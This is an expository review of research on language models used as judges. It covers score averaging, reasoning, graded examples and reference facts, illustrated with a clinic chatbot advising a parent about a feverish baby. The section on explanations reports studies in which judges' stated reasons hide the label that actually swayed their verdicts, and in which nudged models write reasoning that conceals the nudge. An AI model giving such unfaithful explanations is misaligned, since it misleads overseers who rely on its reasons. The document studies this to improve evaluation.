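G-Eval used the average score without testing whether it was better than the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two with and without chain-of-thought. Their judges were GPT-4o, two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for judging. Each test item paired a better reply with a worse one. The items came from RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat,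 safety and reasoning, and from the 1,132 MT-Bench items on which the human votes were unanimous.

The judge scored each reply separately on a scale from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one. With chain-of-thought, it wrote a brief explanation first. Wang and colleagues then took either the most likely verdict or the probability-weighted mean. They counted a tie as half right.

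The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, where a case is one judge with one type of prompt on MT-Bench or on one of RewardBench's four categories. The overall RewardBench accuracies for separate scores were:

| Judge | Most likely score, explanation first | Most likely score, no explanation | Mean, explanation first | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
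| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean chose the better reply on 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half a mark, this adds 3.7 points, out of a total difference of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. On a finer scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of the pairs.

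In the 40 cases where the judge gave scores and Wang and colleagues used the mean of its score distribution, leaving out the explanation worked better 30 times. The explanation seems to do harm by narrowing that distribution. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Dropping the explanation improved the four judges' accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the most likely score, as we would expect if narrowing is the cause, because only the mean uses the spread.

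When the judge had to name the better reply, explaining first mostly helped instead. Without an explanation, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below chance. GPT-4o was an exception, improving from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench without one. A small model apparently can't compare two long texts in a single step, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread. Asking it to score both replies in one prompt largely avoids the problem, perhaps because the first score serves as an intermediate step.

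These results seem to contradict those of Chiang and Lee, whose judge did best when it explained first. But Chiang and Lee averaged 20 runs, each with its own explanation, while Wang and colleagues used one explanation per judgement. The average reflects variation between explanations, which a single run cannot capture. This is probably only part of the reason the results differ, because the two studies also used different judges and measures.

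The spread can also show risk. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting the lower semi-deviation, which measures how far the score may fall below its mean:

σ₋ = √E[max(E[y] − y, 0)²]

Suppose the judge isn't sure whether one reply to the mother contains a dangerous mistake, so it gives that reply a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 1 with probability 0.2. Another reply gets a certain 4. The mean scores are 4.2 and 4.0, which favours the first reply. Subtracting each reply's semi-deviation, 1.43 for the first and 0 for the second, changes the scores to 2.77 and 4.0, which favours the second. This correction changed accuracy on the benchmarks by no more than 0.6 points, but accuracy gives every wrong choice equal weight, while a clinic would give more weight to the dangerous ones.

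### Judges with built-in reasoning

The explanations in these experiments were short, and the models had no special training in reasoning. Both conditions make a large difference on maths and code, which form RewardBench's reasoning category. Llama 3.1 8B, using the mean, scored 81.9% in that category without an explanation and 70.2% with one. Qwen 3 4B, a model half its size, scored 77.1% with its reasoning mode off and 96.1% with it on.

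The Qwen result comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They showed each pair of replies in both orders and also tried giving the non-reasoning judge a short rubric for each type of item. The 4B model's accuracies were:

| Category | No reasoning | No reasoning, with rubric | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
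| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Maths and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

On average, reasoning added 10.5 points and used 1.82 times the computation. It also made the judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. When the order of the replies changed, the judge kept its preference 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without.

Safety is the exception, and it resembles the clinic's problem. Whether a chatbot should refuse a request is partly a matter of policy. The rubric stated which refusals are proper and which are excessive, and the judge couldn't work that out through more reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues write that rubrics helped with safety at every model size, but the rubric lowered the accuracy of their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 47.8% to 44.0%. That model also stayed below 50% on difficult chat with reasoning switched on, so a judge needs some ability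 before either reasoning or a rubric is useful. They report no result for reasoning and a rubric together, the combination the clinic would want.

Yamauchi and colleagues had found a similar limit with GPT-4o. Reasoning raised its correlation with human scores from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but only from 0.664 to 0.666 when it had both.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models of three sizes on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench. Switching reasoning on raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. It also made the smallest model use 19 times as many tokens and the other two about six times as many. The judges wrote a short explanation even with reasoning switched off, so these figures compare long reasoning with short reasoning.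 The difference between long reasoning and none could be larger or smaller.

The gains were greatest in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge they were small, and sometimes reasoning lowered accuracy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge recognised the mistake at once with or without reasoning. In another, a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, reasoning appeared to hurt. The reasoning judge decided that the question was really about one detail, the frequency of the tuning fork, and chose the wrong answer.

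That last example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge without long reasoning may have been right by luck. It chose the right answer partly because it was "more detailed", the same preference that misled it on the maths problem.

Since reasoning helps only on some items, a judge could save money by using it selectively. Asking the model whether it needs to reason doesn't work. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with the Qwen judges, the judges answered yes more than 99% of the time. A small classifier trained on past successes and costs did better. With a pair of 8B Llama models, one of them trained to reason, reasoning on every item gave 79.9% accuracy at 4.12 times the basic cost, while the classifier reached 80.4% at 2.45 times. The classifier could match the accuracy of constant reasoning because it also skipped reasoning on some of the items where reasoning does harm.

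### How much reasoning to pay for

With the strongest current models, the choice is usually between levels of reasoning effort, and more effort often improves accuracy little. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that their judges were no less accurate at the lower effort setting. In Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human pass/fail decisions on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both its default and high settings, but the high setting cost four times as much ($28.61 against $7.07).

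For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, Grayzel reports a large effect of reasoning effort. At its highest setting, the model agreed with the human decisions on 87.5% of the same proofs, while a judge that marked every proof as failing would have agreed on 71.5%. The judges also had a correct proof to compare with, which left them less to work out by reasoning.

More reasoning effort can make verdicts worse. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests judges on records of AI agents operating a computer. GPT-5.6 models sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a small budget cuts the reasoning short. At higher effort, two of the three models got worse at judging whether a step in the task was feasible, because they overestimated what was possible. More effort did help on other questions. With maximum effort, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra slightly outperformed the larger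 GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less.

The older advice to leave out chain-of-thought when scoring doesn't apply to reasoning models. It is based on results from models that reasoned poorly and gave only brief explanations, and on maths and code, reasoning now improves scoring. The order of score and explanation in the visible answer should also matter much less, because a reasoning model has already worked through the problem before it writes either.

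Ties remain a problem for any judge that returns whole numbers. Reading the score probabilities after a long piece of reasoning probably breaks few ties, since the probabilities depend on that one piece of reasoning, although none of these studies measured their spread in reasoning models. Averaging scores from several runs should break more ties, but takes several times the compute.

Evaluation steps might still be useful where a judge would otherwise change its standard from one comparison to the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often judges contradicted themselves when the order of two answers changed. Deeper reasoning reduced these contradictions only slightly, while having the judge first write a rubric for the question reduced them by 16.1%. This makes sense because the rubric stays the same while the arguments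 differ from pair to pair, but greater consistency doesn't mean the rubric is right.

### Whether the explanation shows why the judge decided

People often read a judge's explanation to find out what its verdict was based on. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether the explanation shows this. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with a made-up label attached to each text, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)". On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when it had the recent label and 42 times when the labels were swapped, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts depended on the label. No explanation from either judge mentioned the labels; the reasons given were qualities such as clarity and completeness.

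*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with six judges, found a few that did mention the dates. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B referred to them in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively, when the date labels were swapped, so mentioning the dates didn't remove their influence.

When a question is factual, a judge can reasonably prefer a recent answer, since one from 1950 may well be out of date. That reason hardly applies to stories, where Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved by 71 points. Even when recency is a sensible reason for a choice, the judge's explanation should mention it.

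Both studies asked for the choice before the reason, so the explanations they tested could not have influenced the verdict. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it but doesn't always, as Han and Kim saw when their HealthBench grader contradicted its own explanation. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that question-answering models nudged towards a particular answer wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the nudge.

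The clinic can learn more by changing "seven weeks" to "seven months" in the mother's message and keeping everything else the same. A judge that applies the rule about young babies should then no longer reject the reply on that ground. If the verdict and its reasons stay the same, the judge isn't using the baby's age, even if its explanation discusses the age well.

### Fluent reasoning in the answer being judged

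A judge may also see reasoning that it didn't write. Many models produce a working-out along with their answer, and showing it to the judge seems helpful because it reveals how the answer came about. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, compared judges' verdicts with and without it. On a set of factual questions called Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B had answered only 23.2% correctly, the results included:

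| Judge | Accepts, answer alone | Accepts, with reasoning | Right verdicts, answer alone | Right verdicts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.4% | 79.0% | 54.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

The weaker judges accepted more wrong answers once they saw a fluent argument for them. The same happened when a model judged its own answers. Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can use the reasoning as evidence. Claude's results support this, since it accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it.

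But it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its overall accuracy improved because most of the answers in this set were wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4%. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, every judge accepted more answers than before, since a better writer argues more convincingly for its wrong answers.

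To find out what persuades the judges, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. On another sample of answers, the statements cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% when they came at the beginning of the reasoning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. The answer was the same each time, so the judge was reacting to how smoothly the argument ran. Replacing the true statements with false ones usually lowered acceptance further, but more false statements didn't have a consistently larger effect.

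All of these judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that works out the answer itself is harder to persuade. Until someone tests that, the clinic should give its judge only the reply that the mother will see. If the chatbot argues at length in its private notes that most fevers in babies come from harmless viruses, the judge may accept advice to wait two days, even though the notes don't make that advice any safer for the mother.

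## Graded examples in the prompt

When a judge reasons before its verdict, it works only with what is already in its weights and its prompt. A demonstration can add something new, because it may record the verdict that a nurse reached on a real reply. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*, write a set of k demonstrations as

D = {(x₁, y₁, r₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ, rₖ)}

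Here xⱼ is an example output, yⱼ is its grade and rⱼ is a rationale, or explanation of the grade. Many prompts leave the rationale out. The model may learn something unintended from the examples.

### What an example can convey

The clinic's prompt could include the reply "Keep her cool and see how she is in the morning", sent to the parent of a ten-week-old with a fever, with the verdict "reject" and a short reason. This shows the judge what a verdict should look like and that waiting overnight is too long. Another example could convey an unwritten rule. If the nurses accept "Go to the out-of-hours doctor now", one accepted example can show this even though the rubric never mentions out-of-hours doctors. Several examples together also show how often each verdict occurs.

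Examples can do harm if they are too brief. In *MedUPS*, a 2026 study of models that diagnose uncommon diseases, five examples that gave only the answer lowered the accuracy of every open model and of both frontier variants. The examples probably pulled the models towards short answers with too little reasoning, since the drop was largest for the models that normally reason most. The study didn't try examples that included the reasoning. Although it didn't test judging, its result could well apply to reasoning judges.

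The share of each verdict can act on the judge in a way that has nothing to do with the reply. If a judge treated its examples as a fair sample of the outputs it will meet, their balance would enter the verdict as a prior:

log [p(accept | x) / p(reject | x)] = log [p(x | accept) / p(x | reject)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the share of accepting examples. If two of four examples are accepting, the last term is zero. If three are, the term is log 3, which triples every reply's odds of acceptance, so a 30% chance of acceptance would rise to 56%. If one is, a 70% chance would fall to 44%. Like the threshold in the item response model, this term makes the judge stricter or more lenient without changing what the judge measures.

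Earlier work on classification suggests that models pick up patterns in the examples they are given. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, cite three results: GPT-3 favoured whichever label was most common among its examples, the distribution of the labels mattered more than whether they were correct, and changing the order of the examples could move accuracy by up to 30 points.

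Graded examples can show a model how to interpret a criterion. In a business education case from *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (Takahashi, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2026), adults explained what was wrong with a fictional company's marketing plan. The criteria for one question accepted an answer that said the company had chosen a position crowded with competitors, and also accepted an explanation in terms of "red" and "blue" oceans (crowded and open markets). The human graders treated either as enough. Without examples, GPT-4o rejected an answer that made the first point because it didn't mention a blue ocean. It accepted the answer when the prompt included human-graded examples.

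Accuracy in that study rose from 0.86, 0.57 and 0.81 on the three questions to 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98, but the examples appear to include the answers that the judge was scoring, along with their human scores, so the judge could have copied most of the scores from the prompt. A fair test uses separate answers for the examples and the evaluation. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) does this for a judge of short stories, drawing its examples from 20% of 97 human-rated stories and checking the judge on the other 80%. It groups stories with similar human scores and picks representative ones, so that the examples cover different kinds of story.

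It is less clear how far examples can teach a standard that goes against the judge's training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges that assess whether a user's request is safe. Explaining recent slang or events in the prompt raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. But when the prompt's definition of safety differed from the judges' own, they mostly applied their own. These prompts changed the written definition and not the examples, so changing the examples might work better. The clinic could run into this problem with its ban on giving doses, because a judge may have learned that a correct dose of paracetamol is helpful advice.

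### More consistent verdicts

The first experiments with graded examples aimed to make judges more consistent. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges three example comparisons, one where the first answer was better, one where the second was, and one tie. GPT-4 had written the example judgements. Each test pair consisted of two GPT-3.5 answers to the same MT-Bench question, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

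| Judge | Examples | Same verdict in both orders | Favours first answer | Favours second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | None | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| | Three | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| | Three | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | None | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| | Three | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

With examples, all three judges became more consistent, though GPT-3.5's bias shifted partly from the first answer to the second. GPT-4 agreed with human votes about as often as it did without them. Since the examples also made each call four times as expensive, Zheng and colleagues left them out of their main experiments.

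Consistency may have risen alone because the judges learned from the example of a tie to call evenly matched answers a tie. Two answers by the same model are often about equally good, and a judge that calls them a tie gives the same verdict in both orders without reading the answers any more closely.

Models can now take many more than three examples. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to 128. It scored Llama 3 70B's answers to 200 school maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its scores changed between two runs. The scores became more consistent with more graded examples. The researchers briefly mention that using 256 or 512 brought no further gain. Adding more ungraded questions and answers made almost no difference.

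The grades and rationales in these examples came from a model's own earlier evaluations, made without examples, so they added no human standard. They probably helped by making the judge use the scale more consistently, as a teacher who has just marked 128 papers is less likely to waver over the next one. But if the earlier grades were too generous, the new ones will be too.

Song and colleagues also report that quality improved with more examples, including at 256 and 512. But GPT-4o judged that too, by comparing the explanations it had written with and without examples, in both orders. It picked the ones written with examples more often, and no person rated the explanations. The maths problems have known answers, so a better test would have been whether correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones. Song and colleagues argue that high consistency may be all that a judge needs. That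 would be a dangerous rule for the clinic, because a judge that always accepts advice to wait two days is perfectly consistent, even when a patient needs care sooner.

The extra examples aren't free, either. A prompt with 128 of them was about 23 times as long as a prompt with four.

### Gains on new answers

*Autorubric* has a cleaner test of whether human-graded examples make verdicts more accurate. University students had answered four chemistry questions, and human graders had marked each answer against a list of yes/no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash then made the same 819 yes/no decisions twice, on answers that were not used as examples. It got 639 right (78.0%) with no examples and 661 (80.7%) with five per criterion, balanced between yes and no.

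The examples corrected 54 decisions and spoiled 32, for a net gain of 22. If all the decisions were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the decisions come from only 121 student answers, with six to eight on each, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The gain is modest but probably real. A small model trained on the graded answers had reached 86.8%.

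In another run, even with five examples, the judge was right on only five of 32 answers about whether the student "partially explains" a relationship between two kinds of energy. It tended to give credit where the human graders had not. A separate criterion, worth twice as many points, covered a full explanation, and the graders seem to have treated the two as alternatives, so a student who earned credit for a full explanation didn't also get credit for a partial one. Read literally, though, a full explanation also meets the partial criterion. This would be the kind of unwritten rule that examples ought to convey, but a bare "not met" beside a good answer doesn't give the reason. A rationale such as "not met, because this answer already earns full credit" might have made the rule clear.

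The benefit also depends on the judge. *Autorubric* reports that, on a set of chatbot conversations with six criteria, removing three balanced examples from an otherwise identical prompt lowered exact accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it by 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Each version ran only once, and 0.6 points is about three of 480 decisions. A model also wrote the reference labels, so these differences are weak evidence of how examples affect agreement with people.

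### Pairs on either side of a boundary

Most graded replies would teach the clinic's judge very little. Even without an example, it would accept a reply that recommends an ambulance for a baby who can't breathe. The informative examples are near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies. For a feverish seven-week-old, the clinic accepts "See a doctor today" but rejects "See a doctor today if she gets worse."

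GUIDE, the system that Chu and colleagues built, searches for such pairs. It needs a set of answers that people have graded, and works in rounds:

1. It starts with a pool of examples. Where experts have explained a grade, it keeps their rationale. For the other answers, a model writes one, knowing the correct grade.
2. It tries some random sets of examples and measures how accurately the judge grades a separate validation set with each.
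3. It then changes the best set found so far. For an example in the set, it looks for a "boundary" partner, an answer with very similar content whose grade is one level higher or lower. It either adds the partner or puts it in the example's place.
4. Testing every possible set would cost too much, so a statistical model predicts which of the new sets is most worth trying. The system tests 32 sets per round and keeps the most accurate. If several tie, it prefers the one with more boundary pairs.
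5. Using the winning set as context, the model writes new rationales for the graded answers. It must explain why an answer deserves, say, a 1 and not a 0 or a 2. For any grade below the top one, that includes what is missing for a higher grade.
6. The new rationales join the pool, and the next round begins.

After five rounds, the final set of 4 to 16 examples goes into the prompt for every new answer. In the clinic's version, the rationale for the second reply would be that it mentions a doctor and the right day but makes the visit depend on the baby getting worse.

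Chu and colleagues tested GUIDE with GPT-4o mini on three sets of answers. They compared it with the examples that came with each dataset and with BRIDGE, an earlier system that also searches for accurate sets but does not look for boundary pairs. The table gives the share of answers graded wrongly by one level:

| Answers | Supplied examples | BRIDGE | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| School physics | 26% | 19% | 8% |
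| Chemistry | 31% | 24% | 20% |
| Teachers on mathematics teaching | 37% | 32% | 28% |

Grades that were off by two levels were rare with every method tested. GUIDE's exact accuracy was 92% in physics, 80% in chemistry and 71% on the teachers' answers. Its weighted kappas were 0.62, 0.59 and 0.67, up from 0.42, 0.39 and 0.54 with the supplied examples.

The physics data came with no expert examples, so the supplied-examples prompt for that data contained none. The model was right 74% of the time with that prompt and 75% with randomly chosen examples. Choosing the right examples evidently mattered much more than simply including some.

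GUIDE's advantage over BRIDGE is well supported only in physics, where each test answer was graded on 11 separate ideas, for nearly 700 decisions. In chemistry, the four-point difference is about six decisions out of 140. The two methods differ in how they choose examples and how they write rationales. Chu and colleagues credit both changes but give no separate figures for each. GUIDE is cheap, at $5 to $8 per question, but that price excludes the human grades it starts from.

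### Similar essays or a fixed set

Another common method retrieves new examples for each output, usually the graded ones most similar to it. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) shows why this can go wrong. Llama 3.3 70B graded 101 Austrian school-leaving exams from 1 (best) to 5 (fail), with examples presented in two ways. In one, the model received the graded essays as background in a single prompt. In the other, it went through them one at a time, guessing each grade and then seeing the correct one, before it marked the new exam.

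In the turn-by-turn version, similar essays misled the judge. If the latest examples were very good or very bad, its next grades drifted towards them. A fixed set of one top essay, one average essay and one failed essay worked better, probably because it showed the whole scale. Without turn-by-turn examples, the model never gave a 1.

The order of the examples mattered even when the examples stayed the same. The model marked too harshly when the prompt showed one essay for each grade from best to worst, and too generously when the order was reversed. Mixing the order didn't solve the problem, since it made the grades of good and bad essays less accurate.

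But the study doesn't show that similar examples are always a bad idea. Given as background in a single prompt, the most similar essay produced the best agreement on the final grade:

| Examples | Weighted kappa, final grade |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Most similar essay | 0.48 |
| Four most similar | 0.47 |
| Seven most similar | 0.38 |
| Best, average and worst, in one prompt | 0.46 |
| Best, average and worst, turn by turn | 0.40 |

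Kubesch and colleagues doubt that 0.48 reflects better grading, because the final grade is an average of averages and rounding may have helped. The separate scores support their doubt, since the turn-by-turn fixed set agreed with the human grader better than the most similar essay did on six of the eight and tied on one. Its kappa for the structure of the main essay was 0.49, against 0.22 for the most similar essay. The published percentages fit a total of 78 exams for the most similar essay and 101 for the fixed set, so the two methods were apparently not tested on the same exams. Most methods also ran only once, and a single person had graded each exam, so a gap of 0.02 or even 0.08 means little.

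GUIDE also relies on similarity, but it looks for examples that resemble each other and have different grades, whereas retrieval looks for examples that resemble the new text, whatever their grades. If the three stored replies most similar to the chatbot's latest one were all accepted, the prompt shows the judge what an acceptable reply looks like but not where the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls. Retrieval also changes the balance of verdicts among the examples from one prompt to the next.

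### When most of the examples are accepted

Ahmad and colleagues directly tested the effect of that balance. A small model answered questions about short videos, and Llama 3.1 8B, which saw only text, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. The judge's prompt contained four graded examples, and the researchers varied how many were accepted, from one to three. With each version, they checked the judge on the same 200 answers from each of two datasets.

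Two people labelled each answer, agreeing with a kappa of about 0.69. Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements, 30 in one dataset and 28 in the other, and sided with the more lenient person. If this made the human labels too lenient, the judge's scores are more inflated than reported.

| Dataset | Accepted examples | Judge accepts | Humans accept | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
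| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| | 2 of 4 (set A) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| | 2 of 4 (set B) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| | 2 of 4 (set A) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
| | 2 of 4 (set B) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

With three accepting examples, the judge accepted 86.0% of the NExT-QA answers, 29.5 points more than the humans did, and on MSVD-QA it accepted 19.5 points more. Anyone who used this judge to measure the video model would have reported a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed. With the opposite skew, one accepting example in four, the judge stayed within 1.5 points of the humans on both datasets.

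Balanced examples corrected the total much better than the individual verdicts. On NExT-QA, the judge made 82 errors with balanced set A and 73 with the skewed set, but the 82 nearly cancelled out in the total, while nearly all of the 73 were in the same direction. Kappa with the human labels was very poor for both sets, at about 0.17 for set A and 0.195 for the skewed set. Errors that cancel in an average are still a problem for the clinic, because wrongly blocking one reply doesn't protect a parent who receives a dangerous one.

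A simple prior would have moved the judge in both directions, so it doesn't explain the result. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so accepting examples reinforce the lean while rejecting examples must first overcome it. They didn't record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have tested this. Their results fit the idea only loosely, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the humans did.

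The experiment has other limits. It used one small judge from 2024, and the examples may affect a stronger model less. Only one set of examples was skewed towards acceptance, and the same four examples were used for both datasets, so the second result is not an independent repeat. That set also had one question about causes and two about timing, while the other sets had two about causes and one about timing.

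Ahmad and colleagues argue that question type can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, since the judge's acceptance rates for the three types differed by only about nine points. They also cite results from prompts with a single example. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted an average of 61.0% of answers when the example was an accepted answer and 55.9% when it was a rejected one. But there were only two prompts of each kind, and the acceptance rate for one of the prompts with an accepted example (58.4%) was slightly lower than for one of those with a rejected example (58.7%).

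The result may also be due to the particular content of the four examples. If one of the three accepted answers matched its reference only loosely, that example may have led the judge to accept loose matches, and the share of acceptances would have had little to do with it. Testing several sets with different questions, each skewed toward acceptance, would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the result is a good reason to check the balance of a prompt's examples, but not a reliable estimate of how much the balance matters.

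### Choosing, balancing and redrawing examples

The same experiments show that results can depend heavily on which examples are chosen. Ahmad and colleagues drew five sets at random and tested prompts with one example from each. The acceptance rate on the full NExT-QA test set ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, compared with 55.1% for no example. Some of this spread comes from the video model, which also saw the example and changed the form of its answers. If the researchers had stopped after the first draw, they would have reported a gain of 16.1 points. The average gain over all five draws was 5.9 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so it could not be distinguished from zero.

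With four examples per prompt, and leaving out the set skewed towards acceptance, the rates varied by only 4.2 points. A prompt with several examples depends less on any one of them. The uncertainty of an average over n draws is the standard deviation divided by √n, so with single examples it takes about 12 draws to reduce the uncertainty to two points. With four examples, and the skewed set again left out, the standard deviation is 2.0 points, so four draws reduce the uncertainty to one point. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four draws and a comparison with a prompt that has no examples.

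That advice suits a researcher who wants to know whether examples help in general. The clinic will use only one prompt, so an average over many won't describe its judge. It can draw several sets of examples, pick the set that works best on one group of nurse-graded replies, and measure that set's errors on another group. If the judge's verdict on a reply varies widely from set to set, that reply is a good one to show to a nurse.

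GUIDE's results favour examples in close pairs with different verdicts, each with a reason that refers to the difference. People should grade the examples, because those graded by a model can make a judge steadier, as in the work of Song and colleagues, but can't add information about the clinic's standard that the model lacked.

The examples need to be balanced deliberately, because people usually illustrate a task with good answers, and random sampling can also leave too few bad ones. If the clinic's chatbot is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 20 replies will contain about one rejection. Matching those proportions pushes the judge towards approving bad replies, which is the more dangerous error. Equal numbers of acceptances and rejections are safer, and on a graded scale the set should include both ends. The clinic should also run the same examples in a different order, because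 verdicts that change with the order are being influenced by the most recent example.

A balanced set of examples can still mislead the judge if the verdict correlates with something irrelevant. If all the rejected examples concern young babies and all the accepted ones older children, the judge could learn to reject every reply about a young baby, including "Take her to a doctor today". The clinic therefore needs accepted and rejected replies for the same seven-week-old with the same temperature, so that only the advice differs.

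## Facts about the case: reference answers, long records and evidence that must be gathered

Suppose the chatbot tells the mother, "A doctor here examined her this morning, so she doesn't need to be seen again today." The reply satisfies the clinic's rule if that is true, but it is dangerous if the chatbot has confused two babies. The words are the same either way, so the judge can't use a rubric, reasoning or graded examples to determine whether the claim is true, but it can check the clinic's appointment record.

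### What rewording cannot do

A correct verdict depends on the facts of the case and on a standard to apply to them. A judge with frozen weights has only those weights and its prompt to draw on. If something that decides the verdict is in neither, rewording the prompt can't supply it. (This section is about missing facts; standards that nobody has stated are a separate problem.)

The limit can be written down. Let s be everything the judge sees about a case. For a given set of cases, its accuracy can't exceed

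Σ P(s) × max[P(accept is right | s), P(reject is right | s)], summed over all s

Suppose replies like the one above are true 70% of the time. A judge that can't see the appointment record does best by accepting them all, which makes it right 70% of the time, and rewording the prompt won't raise that figure. With the record in the prompt, the judge could be right every time.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) states the same condition this way: two situations that call for different verdicts must look different to the judge. In one of its examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square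 foot.

They then ran three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but using it made up almost none of the accuracy lost without the document. Low scores without the document are expected, since the labels are about what the document supports. The more useful result is that the stronger model's wider knowledge was such a poor substitute for the document.

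Rewording a prompt often improves verdicts. When Song and colleagues had judges write down what they knew before scoring the Chinese tutoring pitch, for example, two of the judges lowered their scores sharply. The new prompt drew out knowledge that the models already had. The clinic can check whether its model has the relevant knowledge by asking it the underlying question directly. If the model knows that a fever at seven weeks is urgent, a better prompt may get it to use that knowledge when it grades. But if the clinic asks whether this baby saw a doctor this morning, the model can only guess. If a nurse looks up the visit and mentions it while rewriting the prompt, any improvement comes from the added fact.

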